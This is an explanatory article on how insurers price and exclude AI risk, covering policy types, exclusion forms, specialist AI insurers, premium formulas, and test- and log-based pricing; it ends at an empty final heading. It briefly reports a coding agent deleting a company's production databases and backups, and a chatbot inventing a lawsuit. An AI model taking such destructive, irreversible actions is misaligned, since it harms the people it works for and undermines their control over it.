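# How insurers price AI risk, and when their prices understate it

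## How insurance works and what AI cover is sold in 2026

AI insurance covers losses caused by artificial intelligence systems, such as when a chatbot publishes a falsehood about a company, a software agent deletes a customer's records, or a factory robot injures a visitor. A handful of insurers and start-ups sell policies written for these losses. Most companies don't have one, and any protection they have comes from ordinary business insurance whose wording predates the technology.

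Supporters of the specialist market hope it will both compensate victims and produce premiums that reflect how dangerous particular AI systems are, much as life insurers' rates reflect the fact that smoking shortens lives. They reason that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a danger. Several of the most prominent people making this argument work for firms that sell AI insurance. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what an insurer sells and who ultimately pays claims.

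### What an insurer sells

An insurer sells a promise to pay for certain losses if they happen. The buyer pays a premium for cover over a set period, usually a year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the cover. Some policies pay for the policyholder's own losses, such as lost data or a halted business. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. If a company's AI agent wipes the company's own database, the loss is the company's own, but if it wipes a client's database, the client may sue and the company would turn to its liability insurer.

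Suppose 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss, which is the average of the possible payouts weighted by their probabilities, is $10,000 per firm. The insurer adds a loading to cover expenses, capital, uncertainty and profit. If the loading is $5,000, each firm pays a premium of $15,000 for a policy with a $1 million limit. The premium divided by the limit, called the rate on line, is 1.5%. In an average year 100 firms claim, and the insurer pays out $100 million of the $150 million it has earned in premiums. Its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, is 67%.

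Pooling makes an insurer's yearly claims predictable enough to run a business on. If *n* independent policyholders each claim with probability *p*, the number of claims has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 10,000 firms and a 1% chance of a claim, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the insurer will see between 80 and 120 claims in roughly 19 years out of 20. With only 100 firms, the insurer expects one claim a year but has about an 8% chance of three or more, which would cost at least twice the year's premiums.

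All of that depends on the losses being independent. If a single cause, with the same 1% chance a year, could hit all 10,000 firms at once, the expected loss per firm would still be $10,000. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer would pay nothing and keep $150 million in premiums, and in the remaining year it would owe $10 billion, about 67 years of premiums. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once.

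AI carries a lot of correlated risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, account for over 80% of deployments. A defect in one of those models could affect many policyholders at once. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, and one employee each of Anthropic and OpenAI. Co-author Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, he said they cannot price a failure in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at the same time.

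Policies also differ in which year's insurer has to pay. An occurrence-based policy covers accidents that happen during the policy period, however late the injured party sues. A claims-made policy covers claims brought during the period. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that two kinds of policy that matter greatly to AI companies are typically claims-made: directors and officers (D&O) cover, for the liability of a company's leaders, and errors and omissions (E&O) cover, for lapses in professional services. Such policies may also exclude conduct before a "retroactive date". An insurer that writes claims-made cover for a slow-building harm can therefore leave the market before most of the lawsuits arrive.

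### The parties to a policy

An insurance premium passes through several companies on its way from the policyholder, which buys the cover, to the companies that bear the losses. The policyholder usually works through a broker, such as Marsh or Aon, which negotiates with insurers on its behalf. The broker may go directly to an insurer or to a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs, prices and sells policies while an insurer or reinsurer bears most of the losses. The insurer promises to pay claims, and commonly passes part of the risk and premium to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Munich Re is one of the largest reinsurers.

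New kinds of cover often start with an MGA or something like it, because a start-up can supply the expertise without needing billions in capital. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) describes how AIUC sets safety standards and works with large insurers to provide a policy to firms that meet them. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). In such an arrangement, the firm that calculates a premium may bear little of the loss if the calculation is wrong, and brokers and agents usually earn a commission on the sale either way.

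Underwriting is deciding whom to insure and at what price. Much of it is guarding against adverse selection, the tendency of riskier buyers to take up cover when the insurer cannot price each buyer's risk individually. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of cyber insurance, where underwriters examine clients' security at length before accepting them. Insurers also face moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. To limit both problems, insurers can make safety standards a condition of cover, charge careful clients less, audit clients, or refuse a claim when the client has broken the terms.

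### Three kinds of buyer

Firms that use AI are by far the most numerous group. Examples include a bank with a customer-service chatbot, a law office that drafts with a language model, and a retailer whose software agent places orders. There are enough of these firms to form a pool, and many of their likely losses, such as those from a wrong answer or a botched transaction, are modest and happen often enough to leave a record.

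Firms that build products on other companies' models have another reason to buy insurance. Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. A small vendor doesn't have enough money to make such a promise credible on its own. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, smaller vendors bought insurance so they could offer something comparable, because corporate customers wanted it before they would sign. Dattani and Kvist are co-founders of AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it at the time.

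Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. There are too few of them for an insurer to spread their risks over thousands of similar clients, and a serious failure at one could cost more than any single insurer would agree to cover. People who hope to learn about AI risk from premiums also care most about the safety of these developers.

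### Silent cover

An ordinary policy that does not mention AI may still pay for a loss that AI causes. Insurers call this silent cover when nobody priced the policy for such losses. The broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ran in the Hindustan Times. The share is hard to measure, but the estimate is consistent with Trout and colleagues, who say the exposure lies in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies.

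These older policies offer uncertain protection against AI losses, according to a survey of them in the National Law Review. Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which most businesses carry, covers injury and property damage from an "occurrence", meaning an accident, but an insurer may dispute that a chatbot's output qualifies. E&O insurance covers mistakes in professional services, but an insurer may argue that relying on a machine's answer was not an exercise of professional judgment. Employment practices insurance could cover discrimination by a hiring algorithm, though many of these policies do not clearly address decisions that no individual made. D&O insurance could cover shareholder lawsuits against a board for ignoring known faults in the company's AI systems.

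Under silent cover, an insurer collects nothing for AI risk even as that risk grows. Because nobody has adjusted the premium for AI, it contains no information about the risk. Some evidence suggests that underwriters have not looked closely. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the large insurance marketplace, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

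### The exclusion forms

Insurers' most visible response has been to write AI out of their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that an insurer can attach to general liability cover:

- **CG 40 47** removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. "Personal and advertising injury" is the part of a general liability policy that deals with harms such as defamation and some breaches of privacy.
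- **CG 40 48** removes personal and advertising injury only. Cover for physical harm stays in place.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed operations cover, which deals with goods a firm has sold and work it has finished.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million. It says that Google's AI search summaries described a state lawsuit against it that did not exist, and that customers cancelled their contracts. If an ordinary business's chatbot published a similar falsehood, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove the business's general liability cover for the claim. If the chatbot instead gave a visitor instructions that led to a burn, only CG 40 47 would remove the cover.

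How much the forms exclude depends on their exact wording. CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. A second National Law Review article notes that this phrase is broader than most business people expect, because the AI need not be the only cause of the harm. Exclusions that apply to claims "for" a particular loss are narrower. Some insurers have gone well beyond the ISO wording. W. R. Berkley has introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion in several specialty liability lines, and the language it proposed would bar claims tied to any actual or alleged use of AI, including products that merely contain it. Since email, accounting and recruitment software now contain AI, an insurer with such a clause could contest a very wide range of claims. But it might have trouble proving that AI was involved. EconoFact observes that it can be hard to show whether AI played a part in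 a cyberattack or wrote the malware used against a victim.

The number of AI exclusions insurers have filed can overstate how much cover they have removed. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, but describes the rollout so far as limited. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause without requiring it to. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked for, and by October 2026 its spokesman had said that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Many of the 2,369 filings may be similarly routine.

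Brokers are opposing AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said Marsh would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer insisted on doing so. Marsh represents buyers, and it has less to sell them if cover shrinks. Meanwhile, Verisk is considering optional exclusions for other kinds of AI, including agents that act on their own.

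### Cover that names AI

Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. Many now attach endorsements (amendments to a policy) confirming that a security failure still counts as one when AI caused it, and that a payment made on a deepfaked executive's instructions counts as fraud. Insurers use the term "affirmative cover" for cover that names AI losses and is priced for them. It is clearer that the cyber endorsements name AI losses than that they are priced for them.

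These policies also cover less than they appear to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), insurers often set a much lower limit for AI claims within the main limit, so a company with $5 million of cover might receive $500,000. Some exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Cyber policies are generally written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. It used valid credentials and nobody had broken in, so a standard cyber policy might well have paid nothing.

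Policies designed for AI from the outset are meant to fill such gaps. The fullest map of them is by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, who compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found sellers specialising:

- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, centres on model performance. Its main concern is drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when the world stops resembling a model's training data. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the reinsurer's policy for errors by AI models has limits of up to $50 million.
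- Armilla, which launched with backing from Lloyd's in April 2025, emphasises hallucination (a model's confident invention of falsehoods) and AI liability more broadly. In Dawson and Wahl, in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, the company makes the case for underwriting on the evidence of tests and audits.
- AIUC certifies and insures AI agents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview, its founders describe a package of technical standards, periodic audits and insurance. It too has backing from the Lloyd's market.
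- Testudo, a British insurer also affiliated with Lloyd's, specialises in AI risks. S&P Global quotes its enthusiasm for starting to underwrite while the market is young.

Others have picked smaller territories, such as Apollo ibott for autonomous systems and Coalition for deepfakes.

For this map, Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They treat their count as an upper bound because the contract may cover less than the page advertises. The contracts quoted in Bloomberg Law's article support that caution. Some pay only for losses from a "declared and scheduled" model that the client was using for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which on a strict reading might include every large language model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an upstream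 model provider. That is sensible advice for an insurer worried about accumulation risk, but it means that the specialist policies on offer may omit the event that worries insurers most.

### Limits and liabilities

Munich Re's highest limit, $50 million, is a great deal of cover for a small firm but close to nothing for a frontier developer. Insurers specialising in AI risks told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies may be accumulating legal liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be 200 times Munich Re's limit. These insurers have cover to sell, and the newspaper's report gives no calculation, so their estimate is at most a guide to the order of magnitude. There is also a legal reason to expect large liabilities. Section 230, a US law of 1996, shielded websites from liability for what their users posted, but AI companies may get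 less help from it because their systems contribute to the content.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued over pirated copies of about half a million books. That is 30 times the Munich Re limit, for a single dispute over training data in which nobody was physically hurt. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports from the company's papers that insurance did not cover all of it. OpenAI was in a similar position in October 2025. It had arranged cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. People disputed the amount, but the highest figure in Semafor's account was $300 million.

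The developers would apparently buy more cover if they could. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Journal that the largest AI companies are willing to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Lewin-Smith has an interest in advertising unmet demand, but Studer of Marsh also sees too little capacity. Trout and colleagues present limits in the billions as a goal for 2030, which they say insurers can reach only by pooling data and agreeing on standards.

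Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, with the US securities regulator on October 26. In it, the company warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It doubts that any single insurer would have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, and adds that the same may be true of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also calls the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list many risks in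 such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, but these warnings agree with what the sellers of AI cover say.

Anthropic can pay for a good deal of harm without insurance. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, and a $50 million policy would add less than 0.05% to that. The Journal reports that insurers do sell specialty policies to the major AI companies, and that the policies appeal partly because they reassure regulators and investors. A policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it, even when the limit is far below the possible loss. The price of such a policy therefore matters mainly as evidence of the developer's safety, and how reliable that evidence is depends on insurers' incentives.

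### Why an insurer might price risk truthfully

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive and a former Anthropic employee, argued in July 2025 that only insurers that get a risk about right survive. Those that overstate it charge too much and lose customers to competitors, while those that understate it charge too little and are bankrupted by the payouts. In their opinion piece on vendors and insurance, Trout and colleagues likewise claim that insurers' profitability depends on pricing risk accurately, and they conclude that insurers are well placed to assess AI where governments are too slow. AIUC's business depends on other people believing this argument, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it.

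In the invented pool of 10,000 firms, the argument works very well. The true chance of a loss is 1%, and an accurate insurer charges $15,000. A rival that believes the chance is 2% has to charge $25,000 with the same loading, and sells little. Another that believes it is 0.5% charges $10,000 and wins plenty of business. It expects 50 claims in the year but gets about 100, far too many to blame on bad luck. Claims use up all the premiums, leaving nothing for expenses. Within a year or two, the insurer either raises its price or fails.

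That correction was quick because the losses arrived quickly. In the version where one event strikes everybody, with a 1% chance each year, there is a 90% chance that the same three insurers see no event in a decade. The insurer that wrongly believed the chance was 0.5% will then have the same claims record as the one that believed 1%, and more customers. Kvist's argument therefore applies best to frequent, separate errors by the many firms that use AI, and worst to rare disasters. Claims-made policies weaken the argument further for slow harms, because an insurer that stops selling in time may never face the lawsuits that would have exposed its mistake.

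The threat of bankruptcy also gives an insurer a reason to price accurately only the losses it would have to pay, and a policy limit caps those. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $50 million loses $50 million whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has little reason to find out which is more likely. When an MGA sets the price, the insurer and reinsurers behind it pay most of the claims, so the MGA loses little from a pricing error until they notice it and withdraw their backing. An insurer that fails pays claims only up to the value of its assets.

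The other half of the argument, that competitors take customers from an insurer that charges too much, depends on buyers being able to compare prices. Buyers of AI cover often can't. Silent cover has no separate AI price. Affirmative policies do, but they share no standard definition of AI. Bloomberg Law's article quotes one form that defines it by "human-defined objectives" and another that refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and a buyer would need a lawyer to work out which of them includes an AI agent released next year. Buyers also can't tell from the premiums alone whether one policy is cheaper because the insurer thinks the risk is lower or because the policy covers only one scheduled model.

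Finally, the insurer has to be able to assess the risk, and sellers and their critics largely agree that this needs work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* states that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Armilla and AIUC offer testing as the remedy, and the Journal confirms that insurers often underwrite AI policies using simulated trials of how often a system errs. Such trials suit a customer-service agent, which an underwriter can question thousands of times in an afternoon, but the most capable models are harder to assess. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher, a broker that examined the case, concluded that insurers need to understand how such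 models behave in practice and that current methods of measuring this will have to improve.

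## How a premium is set when there is little loss history

An underwriter pricing cover for a new AI agent may have no past claims involving that agent and very few involving anything like it, while an actuary pricing car insurance can work from millions. The underwriter uses the same arithmetic but has to get the numbers from other sources, such as tests of the agent or the cost of similar mistakes by human staff.

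### From expected loss to premium

An expected loss is the amount of insured activity (exposure) times the number of claims per unit of that activity (frequency) times the average cost of a claim (severity). If a delivery firm's vans cover 2 million miles a year and cause one claim every 200,000 miles, at $8,000 a claim, the expected loss for the year is $80,000. Actuaries call a premium that covers only this amount the pure premium.

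The insurer then adds loadings for its expenses and capital. Commissions, salaries and the cost of handling claims are fairly easy to predict, but the cost of capital is harder. Regulators make insurers hold enough money to survive a very bad year, typically one expected once in 200 years. The investors who supply that money want a return on it, which policyholders pay for through their premiums.

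Accumulation risk can make capital the largest part of the price. In the earlier pool, 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, a 1-in-200 year brings about 127 claims instead of the average 100. The insurer needs about $27 million of capital to cover the extra claims, or $2,700 per firm, and if investors want a 10% annual return, each firm pays $270 a year for that capital. If a single event hits all the firms, they all claim in the 1-in-200 year. The insurer then needs $990,000 of capital per firm beyond the expected loss, and each firm pays $99,000 a year for it, almost ten times its expected loss of $10,000.

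Adding customers doesn't remove the risk of a common failure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. Suppose that with probability *q* a common failure replaces the ordinary, separate losses. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average claim falls towards, but never below, *q*(1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)², where *A* is the average claim when the common failure happens and *B* is the average claim when it doesn't. In the example, this leaves a standard deviation of about $99,500 per firm, however many firms join. Large shared failures do happen. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an estimate that one technology provider's outage in November 2025 caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses.

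Insurers also charge extra for uncertainty about the estimate itself, with good reason. Suppose the 10,000 firms' losses are independent, but the insurer doesn't know whether each firm's chance of a loss is 0.5% or 1.5%, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 1%, and the expected number of claims is still 100. But the insurer will see either about 50 claims or about 150, because any error in its estimate applies to every policy, and pooling only evens out chance variation.

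### How much a short record is worth

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a firm's own record with a prior estimate, such as the average for similar firms. They give the firm's record a weight of

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

and give the prior estimate the remaining weight, 1 − *Z*. Here *n* is the amount of experience, for instance in years. The constant *k* is the ratio of two variances: how much one firm's losses vary from year to year through luck, divided by how much the true averages differ between firms. If luck matters a great deal and firms are much alike, *k* is large and a firm's own record counts for little.

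Suppose firms of a certain kind average three small claims a year, and the standard deviation of their true rates equals that average. If claims arrive independently, *k* is a third of a year. After one year *Z* is 0.75, so an insurer would expect a firm that had a single claim to average 1.5 a year (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3), much closer to its own record than to its competitors'. For a disaster that the average firm suffers once in 100 years, *k* is 100 years on the same assumptions. One year without the disaster then has a weight of 1%, and ten such years have a weight of only 9%.

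When *n* is zero, the price depends entirely on the prior estimate, which is often crude for AI. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, describes technology companies buying ordinary errors and omissions cover with an AI endorsement. The insurer bases the price on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, just as it would for a payroll tool. For some risks, Trout and colleagues suggest starting instead from what the same mistake costs when a person makes it. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text or gives bad financial advice exposes a company to much the same claim as an employee who does so. This helps insurers estimate the severity of a claim, but not how often the chatbot will make the mistake. Insurers also can't calculate *k* until they have several years of claims from many firms.

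Data also go out of date. The length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, so it could grow eightfold during a 12-month policy. Suppose an insurer halves the weight it gives to past experience for every four months of age. A firm with steady usage would then never build up more than about 5.8 months of effective experience, even after decades of trading. *Z* could never rise above 0.59 in the small-claims example, and would stay below 0.01 for the once-a-century disaster.

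Trout and colleagues conclude that actuarial models will lag behind the technology and that large stores of claims data will quickly lose their value. That conclusion suits the lead author's employer, AIUC, which is too young to have a long claims record. But people in established lines of insurance report the same problem. Insurance Times quotes a speaker on cyber insurance as saying that AI has cut the time between discovering a software weakness and exploiting it from months to minutes, and that past frequencies no longer predict attacks well enough.

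### Tests in place of claims

The Royal Gazette quotes Freddie Scarratt, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, on the choice facing underwriters. They can study past lawsuits to estimate frequency and severity, or they can plug into clients' AI systems and stress-test them. Trout and colleagues favour testing, and they set out a schematic formula for turning the results into a price:

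Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Insurers estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which run the client's system through realistic tasks and count the failures. These counts resemble an actuarial table but come from simulations instead of past claims. They also describe the client's current system, whereas an industry average can hide large differences between systems. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability, for example, the results varied widely, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards.

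Insurers estimate severity partly from records of past incidents and partly from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. The testers look for the most sensitive data it can leak or the largest payment they can trick it into making. Red teaming can show what damage an attack could do, but not how often attacks will happen. If the testers fail to break a system, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

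An insurer should measure exposure by the amount of AI use, which it could read from the number of requests a client sends to its model provider. Revenue and headcount are poor substitutes, because a client's use often jumps when it moves from a pilot project to full operation. The system factor lowers the premium for clients with good safeguards. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security. The sector factor reflects how an agent's mistake usually costs more in a bank than in a stockroom.

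The accumulation factor is the least certain of these. Trout and colleagues think the risk of many simultaneous claims is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly as companies start to depend on the same few models. Dividing by 1 minus the margin sets aside a share of the premium for profit. The formula has no separate terms for expenses, capital or uncertainty, so in practice the margin has to cover them too.

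### A worked premium

A hypothetical customer-service agent handles 1 million conversations a year. In 10,000 test conversations, it makes three harmful errors. The underwriter assumes that 1% of such errors lead to a claim and that each claim costs $20,000. At that rate, the agent should make about 300 harmful errors a year, leading to three claims and an expected loss of $60,000.

The sector factor is 1.2, because the agent works in a fairly risky sector, and the accumulation factor is 1.25. The system factor is 1, because the tests already reflect the agent's safeguards. Multiplying $60,000 by these factors gives $90,000. The margin is 40% of the premium, so the premium is $90,000 ÷ 0.6, or $150,000.

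That figure rests on only three observed errors. If the errors occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the average number of errors in 10,000 such tests. With those limits, the formula gives a premium between about $31,000 and $438,000. Two underwriters could run the same tests on the same agent and, by chance alone, quote prices that differ by a factor of several.

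More testing narrows this range cheaply. If 100,000 conversations produced 30 errors, the estimate would still be $150,000, but the range would shrink to between about $101,000 and $214,000. Testing can't reduce the uncertainty in the other assumptions. Whether 1% or 2% of errors lead to a claim depends on customers, lawyers and courts, and the higher rate would double the premium. The measured error rate may also be wrong if real customers are angrier or more confused than the ones in the tests.

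### Why testing cannot price very rare events

Another agent that passes all 10,000 tests may still have a failure rate above zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, an underwriter can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is the estimated failure rate of the agent that failed three times.

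For small losses, that may be good enough. But the agent might also have a one-in-a-billion chance per conversation of causing a $100 million loss that its insurer would have to pay in full. At 1 million conversations a year, this would add $100,000 to the expected annual loss, more than all the ordinary errors combined. It would take 3 billion clean tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure is no more common than that. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three would still allow up to 300 of these losses a year. The underwriter would already have assumed far fewer, so the tests would add almost nothing to the estimate.

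Testers can do better by concentrating on dangerous situations. If the disaster can happen only when a customer makes a certain request, and one customer in a million does so, the agent would have to fail one such request in 1,000 to reach the one-in-a-billion rate. About 3,000 clean tests of that request could rule out a higher failure rate. But the testers must think of the request in advance and know how often customers make it, so the underwriter can only guess how likely a failure is if nobody has imagined it.

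### Pricing from an agent's logs

While evaluations of this kind sample what an agent might do, Xu and colleagues propose setting prices from logs of what agents have done. Their unit of insurance is a single episode, which consists of one customer, one task and one trace (the recorded sequence of the agent's messages and actions). They argue that insurers can't price an agent from its model alone, because a command to overwrite a file could be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's payment system.

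Their software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly the agent would be responsible for a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so merely reading a file scores zero. Fixed rules then combine the scores with the customer's circumstances and the terms of the policy to give an expected claim:

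*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *p* is the probability of a loss, *v* is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent, and *ρ* is the share the customer has agreed to bear. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the customer pays) and *C* is the policy limit. The E means an average over the possible sizes of loss. The premium is

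*P* = (1 + *θ*) × (expected claim) + *λ* × CVaR₉₅

where *θ* is an ordinary loading and CVaR₉₅ is the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. The *λ* term charges explicitly for bad outcomes, which the formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* leaves to its other factors.

Xu and colleagues tested pricing from traces on 25,000 simulated episodes. It was off by an average of $569 an episode, compared with $17,700 for charging every user of a product the same price. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then dropped out, and this adverse selection pushed the flat price up further.

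The $569 figure is limited evidence for the pricing method because it is based on generated losses. Insurers have no body of settled claims for AI agents, so the researchers wrote rules to generate the losses, and the pricing method relies on the same kind of information as those rules. An expert review left 295 of 300 of the resulting labels unchanged, but the researchers say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real traces from coding agents, their risk score was a fairly weak predictor of failure. Given a failed run and a successful one, it would rate the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

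The logs may be more useful for preventing losses than for setting premiums. On 1,000 real coding traces, Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that interrupts the agent for a review when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of the review. The rule cut the average claim in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,100, and required a review in 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but reviewed 51.3% of episodes. More accurate premiums alone did not change the worst losses.

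Accurate premiums also did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. With the largest *λ* the researchers tried, the rate at which premiums covered claims and administration rose from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance at the higher price. The researchers also limit the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions. If an agent can take more kinds of action, an insurer needs a larger number of comparable histories before trace pricing becomes reliable, and a general-purpose agent has no natural limit on what it might do.

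### Charging more for ambiguous risks

When neither claims nor tests establish the probability of a loss, underwriters have to use judgment. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) studied how they do this in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*. They sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen US insurance companies and received 171 back, from 43 of the companies. One version described an underground tank of toxic chemicals that might leak. In every case, the best estimate was a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, for an expected loss of $10,000. In the ambiguous cases, underwriters were also told that experts disagreed widely about the probability, and in the cases with an uncertain loss, they were given a range around the $1 million.

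| What the underwriter was told | Average pure premium | Multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and loss both known | $17,500 | 1.75 |
| Probability known, loss uncertain | $24,400 | 2.4 |
| Probability ambiguous, loss known | $27,000 | 2.7 |
| Probability ambiguous, loss uncertain | $32,300 | 3.2 |

The instructions told underwriters to leave out expenses and profit, so the premium for the known risk should have been $10,000. The researchers suspect that some underwriters charged more because they were thinking about their companies' other risks. Ambiguity and uncertainty together added another 85% to the premium.

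Actuaries reacted even more strongly when one cause could produce every loss at once. In a separate survey, answered by 463 actuaries, some priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a component that had a 1% chance of failing. When all the components would fail together, the median price was about 1.2 times the expected loss if the 1% was well established, and about 11 times if it was ambiguous. A defect in a widely used AI model would be much like the ambiguous case.

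Six actuaries returned their forms saying they wouldn't insure the risks described, and all six had received ambiguous versions. In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk that experts disagreed about, at a higher price, but tended to decline at any price if they suspected that somebody was keeping important information from them.

The surveys are limited because the prices were hypothetical and only 9% of the reinsurers contacted gave usable answers. For one plainly described risk, those reinsurers' average answer implied a price slightly below the expected loss. Respondents also couldn't lose customers to cheaper rivals. In a real market, the lowest quote often comes from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Still, an insurer with little information and little competition seems more likely to err by overpricing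 a risk or refusing it than by underpricing it.

A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked US insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some cases two advisers agreed that the chance of damage was 1%. In others they agreed only on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or one adviser chose 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, insurers charged 25% to 30% more in these ambiguous cases. Averaging, rather than a dislike of ambiguity, may explain much of the increase, because the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which justifies charging 25% more. The 1993 surveys gave a single best estimate, so averaging can't explain their results in the same way.

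Actuaries and underwriters appear to set these loadings by simple rules of thumb, according to Dietz and Niehoerster (2019). Kunreuther and colleagues quote the calculation of one actuary who was asked to price an ambiguous 35% chance of losing $100,000. The actuary multiplied the expected loss of $35,000 by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside it, and asked for $43,750. An outsider who saw only that premium couldn't distinguish it from the price of a well-established 43.75% chance of the same loss. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% without knowing that the others have, the price nearly doubles. Kunreuther and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers make each of them record the adjustment openly.

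### Whether AI tests are fit for underwriting

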